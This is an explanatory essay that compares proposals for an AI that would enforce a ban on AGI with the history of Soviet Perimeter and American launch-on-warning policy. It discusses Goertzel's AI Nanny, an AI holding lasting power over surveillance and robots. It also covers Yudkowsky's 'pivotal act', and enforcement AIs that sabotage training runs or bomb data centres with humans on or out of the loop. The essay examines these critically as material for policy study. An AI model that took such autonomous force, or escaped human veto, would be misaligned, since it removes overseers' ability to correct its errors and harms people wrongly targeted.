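# Lessons from automated nuclear retaliation and launch on warning for autonomous AGI enforcement

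## What autonomous AGI enforcement would be, and the nuclear terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers believe that building ASI with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, and that AGI would quickly lead to ASI because it could do the research. They want governments to ban the work worldwide until somebody knows how to do it safely. Under autonomous AGI enforcement, an AI would look for violations of such a ban and act to stop them without a human decision.

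Nobody has built an AI to police AGI, and no treaty exists for it to enforce. The closest historical experience comes from nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built sensor networks to detect a missile attack and made plans to answer one within minutes. Soviet engineers also built Perimeter, a system for getting a retaliatory launch order through after an attack had killed the leadership. Both governments had to decide how far to trust a machine's alarm and how much of the decision to retaliate to leave to a person, and an AI that policed AGI would raise similar questions.

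### The ban, and what a monitor would look for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of the ban. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI. Its argument starts from how developers build modern AI. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and no one can read from them how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. If such a system became more capable than the people running it and had the wrong goals, they might not get a second attempt.

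Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, so their argument does not depend on this outcome being likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" result if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The ban has to be worldwide because a partial one would mostly change who gets there first. In 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint US–Chinese pause.

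Some people who fear ASI doubt that states would keep such a promise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that militaries want the hazardous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would assume the other was cheating unless someone could check. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They favor a different regime from MIRI's, but theirs also depends on monitoring.

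Most of the things to monitor are physical. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, draw a lot of power and come from a short supply chain. The MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It bans runs above 10²⁴, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and places no limits on smaller ones. Anyone holding chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, power consumption data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

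Research is harder to monitor because developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary hardware. To monitor it, the draft relies on interviews, checks on where researchers work, embedded auditors and informants. The small size of the field helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

AI is an obvious choice for sifting all this data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already collects over a million pieces of encrypted data from some 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. A comparable regime for chips would likewise produce more data than human analysts could handle.

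The sensors, though, detect only a proxy for AGI. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), a lawyer argues that a ban on "whatever might cause extinction" cannot be enforced until it is too late, and that nuclear agreements work because they set thresholds for measurable precursors, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same kind of rule. An AI could correctly detect a breach of that limit and still be wrong about the danger, or miss a dangerous project that stayed under it.

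The line also moves, because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below even the draft's monitored band. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the threshold at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide compliance into three jobs: keeping resources from piling up outside the control regime, detecting capacity that is already outside it, and preventing escape from within. A monitoring AI would mostly do the detecting, and the capacity it had to find would get smaller every year.

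### Reporting and enforcing

The same monitoring system could either report or enforce. A reporting AI detects suspected AGI development and reports it to humans, who decide what to do. An enforcing AI has authority to act against suspected development without a human decision in each case, although people would still have written its rules and switched it on.

The acts open to an enforcing AI run from mild to lethal:

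- **Alert.** It warns governments or inspectors. A reporting AI never goes further than this.
- **Access cut-off.** It suspends a cloud account or locks chips remotely. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches inside chip clusters, and hardware locks that need continuing approval from several countries, as options that their own draft leaves out.
- **Cyber sabotage.** It corrupts training data or weights, makes chips fail more often, or attacks a data centre's cooling and power. All of these are on the list that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw up for states.
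- **Physical attack.** It destroys the data centre or the power plant that feeds it.

Mistakes also get harder to correct further up this scale. The owner of a wrongly suspended account can appeal and have it back within days. The owner of a covertly corrupted training run may never learn that there is anything to appeal against, because training is hard to predict and the run may just look disappointing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count this secrecy as an advantage, since attacks that leave few traces cause little diplomatic trouble, but it is a serious drawback for catching errors. A missile strike is obvious to its target but can't be reversed.

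Even the alert can be dangerous. If governments have publicly promised to treat any attempt at ASI as a threat to their survival, a false alert goes to people who are already prepared to order a bombing.

### Who has proposed what

The clearest case of machine authority, and the oldest of the well-known proposals, is the AI Nanny described in Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The Nanny would be an AI somewhat smarter than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge force of robots. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, followed in 2012. One of the Nanny's preset goals is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals, and another is to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel, an AI researcher, reasons that ever smaller groups can do ever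 greater damage, that government regulators are too slow to keep up, and that humans will become steadily less able to monitor technology themselves.

The Nanny's main restraint is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The Nanny itself would predict what people would oppose, so this restraint is much weaker than a human veto, which is a person's power to stop an action that a machine has recommended or begun. Goertzel concedes that the machine might misread its goals, including the goal of staying open to correction, but defends the idea as better than the alternatives.

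Of the others, Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, comes nearest to this. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects five more actors to gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the first. He argues that whoever first has an AGI they can control must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that stops everyone else. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI, using nanomachines to hunt them down. He says he does not advocate this, but uses it to show how much power a pivotal act would need, and he argues that no weak and safe version exists. This is some way from a standing police force, because humans would choose the act once and the AGI would carry it out, although no person would review the case of each chip. Some pivotal acts involve no policing. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work, includes one in which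 an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at high speed so that they have time to check their work.

Some people who share the underlying worry objected to the idea. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argued against building institutions that plan to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He held that the intention itself does damage well before anyone has an AGI to act on it.

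The other proposals keep people in charge of force. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers dangerous inventions in general and asks what could protect civilisation if one let almost anybody cause mass destruction. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Algorithms classify what the wearer is doing and relay anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" looks at the feed and chooses a response, such as questioning the wearer over the audio link or sending police. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He later told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what a general defence would require.

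Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any country that races for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, first through espionage and covert sabotage and then, if those fail, through open cyberattacks and perhaps strikes on data centres. Governments make all of these decisions. AI would serve as an inspector, examining code on site and reporting only whether it complies, without leaking secrets, which makes it almost purely a reporting AI. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), add that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of its rivals' projects and can sabotage them.

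The MIRI draft goes furthest in writing the use of force into law. Its Article XII lets a member state sabotage, seize or bomb AI infrastructure, as a last resort and on credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. The state must publish its reasons, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. Before it comes to force, a state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Council calls for an inspection. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they attack. In "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", the draft relaxes its requirement that states try gentler measures first. If AI progress ever came to be measured in hours, states would face pressure to automate their decisions under this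 exception. MIRI's public case for a ban, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also refers to military force by signatory nations.

Bostrom, MIRI and the MAIM proposal leave force to humans, and Yudkowsky has humans order a single act. Of these, only Goertzel gives a machine continuing authority, though a few later writers have sketched simpler "AI police" along his lines. Policy work in 2026 has focused on treaties and verification, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy, but even a treaty looks distant. Before the US–Chinese talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that no one should expect the talks to produce a treaty.

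### Missiles, warning and the three postures

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. Satellites that watch for the heat of rocket exhaust detect a launch within a minute or so, and ground radars pick up the warheads later, as they rise above the horizon. The two kinds of sensor measure different things, so an error in one seldom recurs in the other unless there is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. In the time left before impact, analysts must judge the signal, commanders must reach the head of state, and an order must get to the launch crews.

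A nuclear state can plan to fire at different points in this sequence.

| Posture | When the missiles leave | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before any warhead lands | Sensor evidence that an attack is coming |
| Launch under attack | While the attack is in progress | Sensor evidence; in Soviet usage, the first detonations as well |
| Ride-out retaliation | After the attack, with the forces that survive | The attack itself |

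American writers often use "launch under attack" to mean launch on warning, which causes confusion in discussions with Russian writers. The difference mattered in Soviet usage because a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is much better evidence of an attack than a signal from a warning system.

Ride-out retaliation is the safest posture against error, but missiles in fixed silos may be destroyed before they can be fired, which is one reason to keep some at sea. An enemy may also attempt a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off the people who could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such a strike. Launch on warning avoids both problems, but it depends entirely on the sensors being right, since no one can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

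These terms carry over to AGI fairly directly. An enforcing AI that wrecked a data centre based on chip purchases and power readings would be acting on warning. Riding out the attack would mean responding only after someone had built an ASI, and Yudkowsky and MIRI think nobody would be left to do so.

### Two kinds of error and three places for a human

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm, which is a warning of something that is not happening. An example is the 1983 report of American missiles that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be mistaken. It can also fail by a missed detection, when a real event produces no warning. For a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other. If the system raises an alarm on weaker evidence, it will detect more real attacks but also mistake more harmless events, such as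 passing flocks of birds, for attacks.

Where to set that threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Bostrom supposes that after terrorists had ruined a few major cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Someone who thinks missing an AGI project would mean extinction has reason to accept a far worse ratio. That reasoning holds only if a false alarm does little harm, and in the nuclear case a false alarm could itself start the war. An enforcing AI that could only suspend accounts could therefore act on weak evidence, but one that could bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres would need much stronger evidence.

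Military writers describe a person's role in an automated decision as in, on or out of "the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene. A reporting AI keeps a human in the loop, such as Bostrom's freedom officer. An enforcing AI puts people on the loop or, like Goertzel's Nanny, out of it.

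Being on the loop is useful only to the extent that the supervisor has time to intervene. Someone supervising account suspensions has days to reverse a bad one, but someone supervising an automated cyberattack may have seconds, which is little different from being out of the loop. Requiring approval in advance can also fail as a check. An officer whose console has been right a thousand times may approve its next recommendation despite evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

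## Testimony from designers: how Perimeter worked and how automatic it was

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces and spoke about it after the Cold War. In the early 1990s John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed retired Soviet generals, officials and missile designers. Several of them described a system that could retaliate even if the Soviet leadership had been killed. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares their accounts with American intelligence estimates of the period. The witnesses agree on the system's purpose and most of its parts, but they disagree on the question most relevant to an enforcing AI, which is whether a person or a set of sensors would have given the final order.

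### An order that might not get through

Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would leave them with working missiles and no way to tell the crews to fire. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces (the service that ran the land-based missiles), calculated that after a full-scale American strike the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. The missile ministry's research institute, TsNIIMash, put the figure at 6%, and the Rocket Forces' institute put it at 10%. Kalashnikov blamed communications, saying that out of a hundred silos that survived, only two would be able to launch. He complained that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. General Andriian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's secret manual on strategy, said planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal could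 do unacceptable damage, a level that only the Rocket Forces institute's estimate came near.

The General Staff had made the problem harder in the early 1970s, when it set out to make sure that nobody could fire a nuclear weapon without permission. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, one design criterion was that the probability of an unauthorised launch should be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig learned this in an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces. The criterion shows that the designers took the danger very seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what they achieved, because nobody can test a probability that small. They also studied how many people should take part in a launch decision.

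But a missile that needs a signal from Moscow to fire is useless once Moscow is destroyed. Danilevich told Hines that after the work on unauthorised launch, the General Staff turned to "the opposite question", how to guarantee that the missiles would launch. Engineers first duplicated the launch order across telephone, radio and other channels. Then they added command rockets, which carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and could broadcast the order from above. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of control systems for the Rocket Forces, said that the silos for these rockets could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

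### From the preliminary command to the launch

Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. In peacetime the missiles were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. In a war the sequence would have gone roughly like this:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, and officers at the command centre of the General Staff check it.
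2. The duty officer sets up a conference call on a dedicated secure network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". This connects the system so that a launch order can physically travel through it. It launches nothing.
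4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. If the leaders are still alive and in contact, they decide whether to retaliate. They are free not to. Khromov thought they might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered on the assumption that it was an accident.
6. If the leaders are gone, a reserve command post takes over. The preliminary command has already given it authority to launch, on conditions. It must confirm the nuclear explosions, and it must establish that it has lost both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff.
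7. The reserve post orders the command rockets to launch, and they broadcast the order to the missiles.

Perimeter proper is the last part of this, the rockets and the apparatus for launching them. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, described much of the hardware. In his *New York Times* article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) places the likely reserve post in a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles south of Moscow. He describes what Podvig calls the preliminary command as a "fail deadly" message carrying part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally withholds. With that part, the bunker can put together a complete launch order. Once electronic devices in the bunker detect a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the order goes out through a buried low-frequency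 antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, some in silos and some on trucks. These record the instructions and launch themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they pass over the missile fields and transmit directly to the missiles below, which fire without any action by their own crews.

Since the broadcast bypassed the missile crews, the bunker was the last place where anyone could have said no.

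Podvig points out that because the preliminary command was not a launch order, the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high". Leaders who would never have launched missiles because of a doubtful radar report might well have armed the system because of one. After that, safety depended on the conditions at the reserve post and on the people or machines that checked them.

### The test of 13 November 1984

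Blair's best physical evidence is an exercise that American intelligence tracked but did not at first find unusual. The Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the General Staff began the exercise by sending the "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. Once the rocket had flown within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to one of them, which launched and flew to the test range on Kamchatka.

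This is good evidence that the chain of radio links worked, and that a rocket in flight could launch a missile far away. It can't show how automatic the system was. There was no nuclear explosion, so somebody must have simulated that condition or left it out. American sensors would have detected the same two launches whether officers turning keys or a circuit closing had triggered the radio station's order.

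### Who or what gave the last order

On this question the witnesses contradict each other.

| Witness | Position | Record | What set off the command rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Rocket Forces, in charge of control systems | December 1992, notes | Sensors, once leaders had switched the system on in a crisis |
| Danilevich | General Staff, strategy | December 1992, tape | An order; the General Staff looked at an automatic trigger and dropped it |
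| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser on strategic arms in the Communist Party's Central Committee | June 1993, notes | Either an order from the centre or, once leaders had unblocked them, sensors |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of TsNIIMash | September 1993, notes | Not sensors: he designed a sensor trigger and the military rejected it |
| Blair's sources | Designers and operators, unnamed | Published October 1993 | A small team carrying out mechanical steps, with everything else automated |
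| Valery Yarynich | Retired colonel who worked on the system | His book of 2003 and later interviews | Three duty officers in a bunker |

Yarynich's version reached a wide public through *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the American journalist David Hoffman.

Kataev gave the most mechanical description. In his account, each command rocket had its own trigger, wired to sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density. A leader who expected to die would "unblock" the triggers from the centre, and each rocket would then fire when its sensors detected a nuclear strike. He did not mention any check on whether Moscow was still answering. In Blair's article, by contrast, a single station checks for both explosions and silence from the General Staff before any rocket launches. A faulty sensor could therefore do much more damage in the system Kataev described.

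Surikov told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. He briefed his director at TsNIIMash and then Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, and both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the design, evidently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Akhromeev's adviser Korobushin had persuaded him to reject it. But Korobushin had told Hines nine months before Surikov's interview, "somewhat spontaneously and with anger", that the Dead Hand existed and was in service.

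Danilevich's answer was less clear-cut, perhaps because Hines had it on tape. He first described a command rocket that would launch after a hit, once seismic activity showed that the hit was massive, and would signal the remaining weapons to fire. Hines said that in the American equivalent somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket, and Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right." When Hines returned to fully automatic systems, Danilevich called them "a dangerous business because automation is automation". He said that such a system could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the General Staff had rejected the idea and not developed it. These statements are consistent if sensors reported the explosions and a human launched the rocket.

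Hines concluded from this evidence that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets, and that TsNIIMash probably developed the automatic trigger as far as a design and possibly a prototype. He thought it unclear whether anyone had fully deployed and activated the trigger.

Podvig, writing thirty years later, reports finding Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss an automatic mode in which the reserve post would issue the launch order once all its conditions were met. The proposal was to switch this mode on during a "threatening period" and tell the United States. The same documents indicate that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

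### How far to trust the witnesses

In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, the study they delivered to the Pentagon, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) ranked their interview records by quality: transcripts of tapes first, then records based on notes, then summaries that the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. Many of the Russians disliked tape recorders. Of the four who spoke to Hines about the trigger, only Danilevich has a taped record on the subject, and part of a key sentence is inaudible.

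The two witnesses for a working sensor trigger were also not independent. The interviewers tried to question people separately so that colleagues would not influence one another's answers, but Hines interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. Kataev repeated and extended the story six months later, with another former colleague present. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

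The two men's motives also favor Surikov's account. Korobushin was telling a former adversary that an American attack on the Soviet leadership would have failed, which must have been satisfying. Surikov had every reason to boast of a system he had designed, but he said that his superiors had refused it, and such an admission is usually more credible than a boast. However, Korobushin's advice supposedly led to the trigger's rejection, so it is odd that he insisted it was running. Perhaps Surikov was wrong about that advice, or perhaps Korobushin meant the command rockets as a whole and used the word "automatically" too broadly. Nobody could ask Akhromeev. Hines interviewed him in February 1991, but Akhromeev died later that year, before Surikov told his story.

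Rank did not guarantee knowledge either. Korobushin assured Hines that the Soviet military had never studied limited nuclear strikes, even in theory. Danilevich, who wrote the analysis for the strategic exercises, described in some detail how the exercises rehearsed such strikes after 1980. When Hines asked another general which of the two would know more about nuclear doctrine, he chose Danilevich, and said that Korobushin was technically very knowledgeable but might not know the context of the orders he carried out. His answer is of limited help in judging their accounts of Perimeter, because whether a trigger sat in a silo is a technical question, and Korobushin ran the control systems.

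The dates also differ. In Hines's text, the automatic system was operating by the late 1970s, but in his notes of the interview with Kataev, the rockets were "definitely operational by the early 1980s". The date most often given for Perimeter's entry into service is January 1985, two months after the test that Blair described. If witnesses misremembered when the system entered service by five years or more, they may also have misremembered what was in it.

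Very few documents are available to help settle the question. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the Pentagon study for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They treated the status of the Dead Hand as an open question, and noted that both Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga had written that the automatic trigger had become operational. Podvig's documents are the best evidence against that view, since planners wrote them at the time and had no foreign audience to impress. But Podvig also writes that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the people in the reserve post would have had.

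On balance, Perimeter was probably a heavily automated way of sending an order that a person still had to give. 

Two recent papers describe Perimeter differently. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) calls it "semiautonomous", with launch authority passing to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, which fits the testimony fairly well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents it as an automatic and largely irrevocable mechanism, and as a warning about commitments that nobody can override. That description fits the design that Surikov says Akhromeev rejected.

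The people in the bunker may still have made little difference. Blair and Yarynich both describe a crew there, but Blair's crew performs "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. The three officers would have lost contact with Moscow, their instruments would show nuclear explosions, and their orders would be to launch in exactly this case, so they could prevent a launch only by disobeying. Podvig expects that someone would have assessed the overall situation, but no exercise could have tested this, because everyone in an exercise knows that Moscow is still there.

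### The case for building it, and the trouble with secrecy

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. A leader who gets an unclear warning of attack, and believes a real attack would destroy the ability to retaliate, has a few minutes to choose between firing on bad evidence and perhaps never firing at all. Perimeter lets the leader send the preliminary command and wait instead. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and nothing launches, but if it is true, the retaliation happens whether or not the leader survives. Podvig's reading of the procedure supports this argument. He writes that the sequence of commands let the leadership avoid relying on uncertain information from the early-warning system.

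The argument is good, but it depends on leaders trusting the backup, and the testimony gives some reason to doubt that Soviet leaders did. Surikov told Hines that the truly knowledgeable military and civilian leaders did not believe their systems could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Kalashnikov thought in 1993 that improvements to the central control system had still not solved the problem. Korobushin was proudest of a different control system, which could carry a decision from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds, fast enough to fire before American warheads landed. The argument also ignores how arming the system affects the risk of accident. Blair called the risk of an accidental launch impossible to know but thought it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when leaders would have switched the system on.

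Danilevich thought there were better ways to get the same reassurance. A reserve of mobile and submarine-based missiles that an enemy can't destroy also allows a leader to wait, and no decision has to depend on sensor readings alone. He said that by 1992, better warning and missiles that could fire within seconds had given leaders enough time to gather and decide together, so automatic systems no longer made any difference.

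The usual objection to Perimeter is that nobody told the Americans about it. Guaranteed retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and Stanley Kubrick had joked about this in *Dr. Strangelove* twenty years before the 1984 test. Korobushin unintentionally supported the objection when he spoke to Hines about PD-59, an American directive of 1980 which, by published accounts, envisaged early attacks on Soviet leaders and their command posts. He said that PD-59 "would have been futile" because of the Dead Hand. The Americans who wrote PD-59 did not know that. If they had come to believe that killing the leadership would prevent retaliation, they would have learned otherwise only after the war had started.

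Danilevich said that Soviet officials at every level repeated the threat to answer a single American nuclear weapon with the full arsenal. He called these statements propaganda and said that if such an attack had really happened, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Moscow thus advertised an automatic response that it did not intend to carry out, while keeping quiet about machinery that came closer to being automatic. The planners who proposed notifying the United States when the automatic mode was turned on had evidently seen this problem, but the leadership did not take up their idea. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, including their delays and guards against decapitation, and that Washington might not have believed the explanation.

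Anyone who defends Perimeter as a deterrent has to explain why it was kept secret. Secrecy does not damage Yarynich's argument that the system could make Soviet leaders more patient in the same way, because those leaders knew about it. His argument needs evidence that some leader was, or would have been, more patient because of Perimeter, and no such evidence has turned up.

### How the United States handled the same problem

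The United States also had a system, the Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS), that put radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles so that the Air Force could broadcast launch orders after an attack. Hines thought the Soviet command rockets were similar in concept, and Danilevich said that the Americans had built theirs first. Hines told Danilevich that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket.

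In case the president had died, the United States relied on pre-delegation, which gave military commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation. According to Blair, such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they were still in force. The conditions, which resembled Perimeter's, were a loss of communications with the national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair called this the American counterpart of the Soviet system, relying less on gadgets and more on spreading launch authority among commanders. He covers this in a single paragraph and cites no documents for it, so the comparison depends on the reliability of his sources.

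If he is right, the two countries set nearly the same conditions but differed in who or what checked them. Under pre-delegation, a senior officer with staff, training and some knowledge of the political situation decides whether the conditions hold, and the main danger is that the officer gets it wrong or goes further than the president wanted. Under Perimeter, a small crew and a set of instruments check the conditions, and the main danger is a technical fault combined with a crew that obeys its instructions. Soviet designers may have preferred the second danger because it left fewer people with the power to start a war. Blair wanted neither, and urged the United States to revoke any pre-delegation and both countries to take their forces off alert.

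*Out of the Loop Again* cites a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for the United States to build its own Dead Hand.

### Arming an enforcing AI, and the evidence it would need

Perimeter's arming rule would be easy to copy. The system stayed off in peacetime, and the country's top leaders had to agree to switch it on. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on, rather than defending its sensors. Under the same rule, an enforcement AI would nearly always be limited to reporting, and named officials would have to agree before it could do more.

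The rule worked, to the extent that it did, because the Soviet command expected to know when Perimeter was needed. Podvig writes that Soviet officers assumed a nuclear war would follow a long crisis. A hidden AGI project might come with no crisis at all, so a government that feared one would be tempted to leave its AI armed for years. The officials who armed it would have approved a general policy without knowing anything about the particular data centre it eventually attacked. They might also have approved it lightly because, like sending the preliminary command, signing the approval would cause no immediate destruction. It would help if the authority lapsed after a set time unless the same officials renewed it. The Soviet testimony includes little about how anyone would have switched Perimeter off again. When Hines raised the possibility of turning such a system on and off, Danilevich moved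 on to mobile missiles and submarines.

Perimeter's conditions are much harder to copy. It needed evidence that nuclear weapons had already exploded on the country's own territory, which is very hard to mistake. An enforcing AI that waited for the equivalent event would act too late, so it would have to rely on weaker evidence. The strongest evidence available before that point would probably come from an inspector inside an undeclared data centre, who could report to a government that makes the decision itself.

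Perimeter also required a loss of contact with the leadership. The same requirement for AGI would forbid most of what people mean by autonomous enforcement, because an AI that could reach the responsible officials would have to report to them and wait. It would act alone only after losing contact, and its designers would then have to worry about anyone able to cut the connection, including the project under suspicion. Even in the Soviet case the two conditions were not fully independent, since one nuclear explosion near the command posts, from an accident or a single stray missile, could have satisfied both at once. Khromov thought that Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion pass. A machine that checked only those two conditions would have retaliated, unless its designers had also made it take the number of explosions into account.

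## Government records: launch on warning and the rule that a human decides

Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait for proof of an attack. In the same decades, the United States prepared to fire its land-based missiles before the first Soviet warhead landed. The evidence for this is better than the testimony about Perimeter because it is mostly memos and studies that officials wrote for one another at the time. The National Security Archive (2019) has published 34 of these documents, dated from 1958 to 1981. But government reviewers blacked out nearly all of one critique, whose author called the policy "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective", and the date when planners first believed they could launch on warning remains secret.

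### The time a president would have had

Soviet missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, and the first radars able to detect them, in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' warning. In 1975 researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked closely with the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles (the main American land-based type) would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. With radar alone, that left eight minutes for officers to check the alarm and find the president, and for the president to hear the options and choose one. The satellites that entered service in the early 1970s detected launches almost at once, which extended the eight minutes to about 20. Commander James Martin gave the same figure to a government committee on arms control at around that time.

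The seven minutes were open to dispute. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas counted four minutes to decode and transmit the order, and another 11 for the launch crews to receive, authenticate and carry it out. Those 15 minutes would have used up all the time that a radar warning gave. The 11 minutes included a deliberate delay, so that no crew would fire before the others were ready. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the Archive that launching took three minutes at most.

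Submarines made the problem much worse. In mid-1981 Pentagon analysts studied attacks on the American command system, and in one of their scenarios only three and a half minutes passed between the first missile leaving the water and the attack on the communications needed to order a launch. They found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough, and rated the chance of an assured launch under attack "extremely low", although the option had been in the war plan for almost two years.

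In 1960 the planning staff of the National Security Council pointed out that a president could launch bombers on a doubtful warning and recall them if it proved false, but could not recall a missile. The staff doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. President Reagan made the same distinction in 1981, when he ordered that the country be prepared to launch its "recallable bomber forces" on warning but made no such commitment for missiles.

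### How the option got into the war plan

In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised President Eisenhower on science, told him that infrared sensors might give enough warning to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them. The Air Force liked the idea more than the Pentagon's civilian leaders did. When General Bernard Schriever used it in 1962 to argue for warning satellites, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was by one witness's account "furious". McNamara reportedly said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. The quotation comes from an interview long afterwards, but McNamara did refuse to deploy the satellites that summer, partly because he thought hardened silos had made early warning less important. He knew launch on warning was feasible,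 because a year earlier he had assured a senator that 15 minutes was long enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles.

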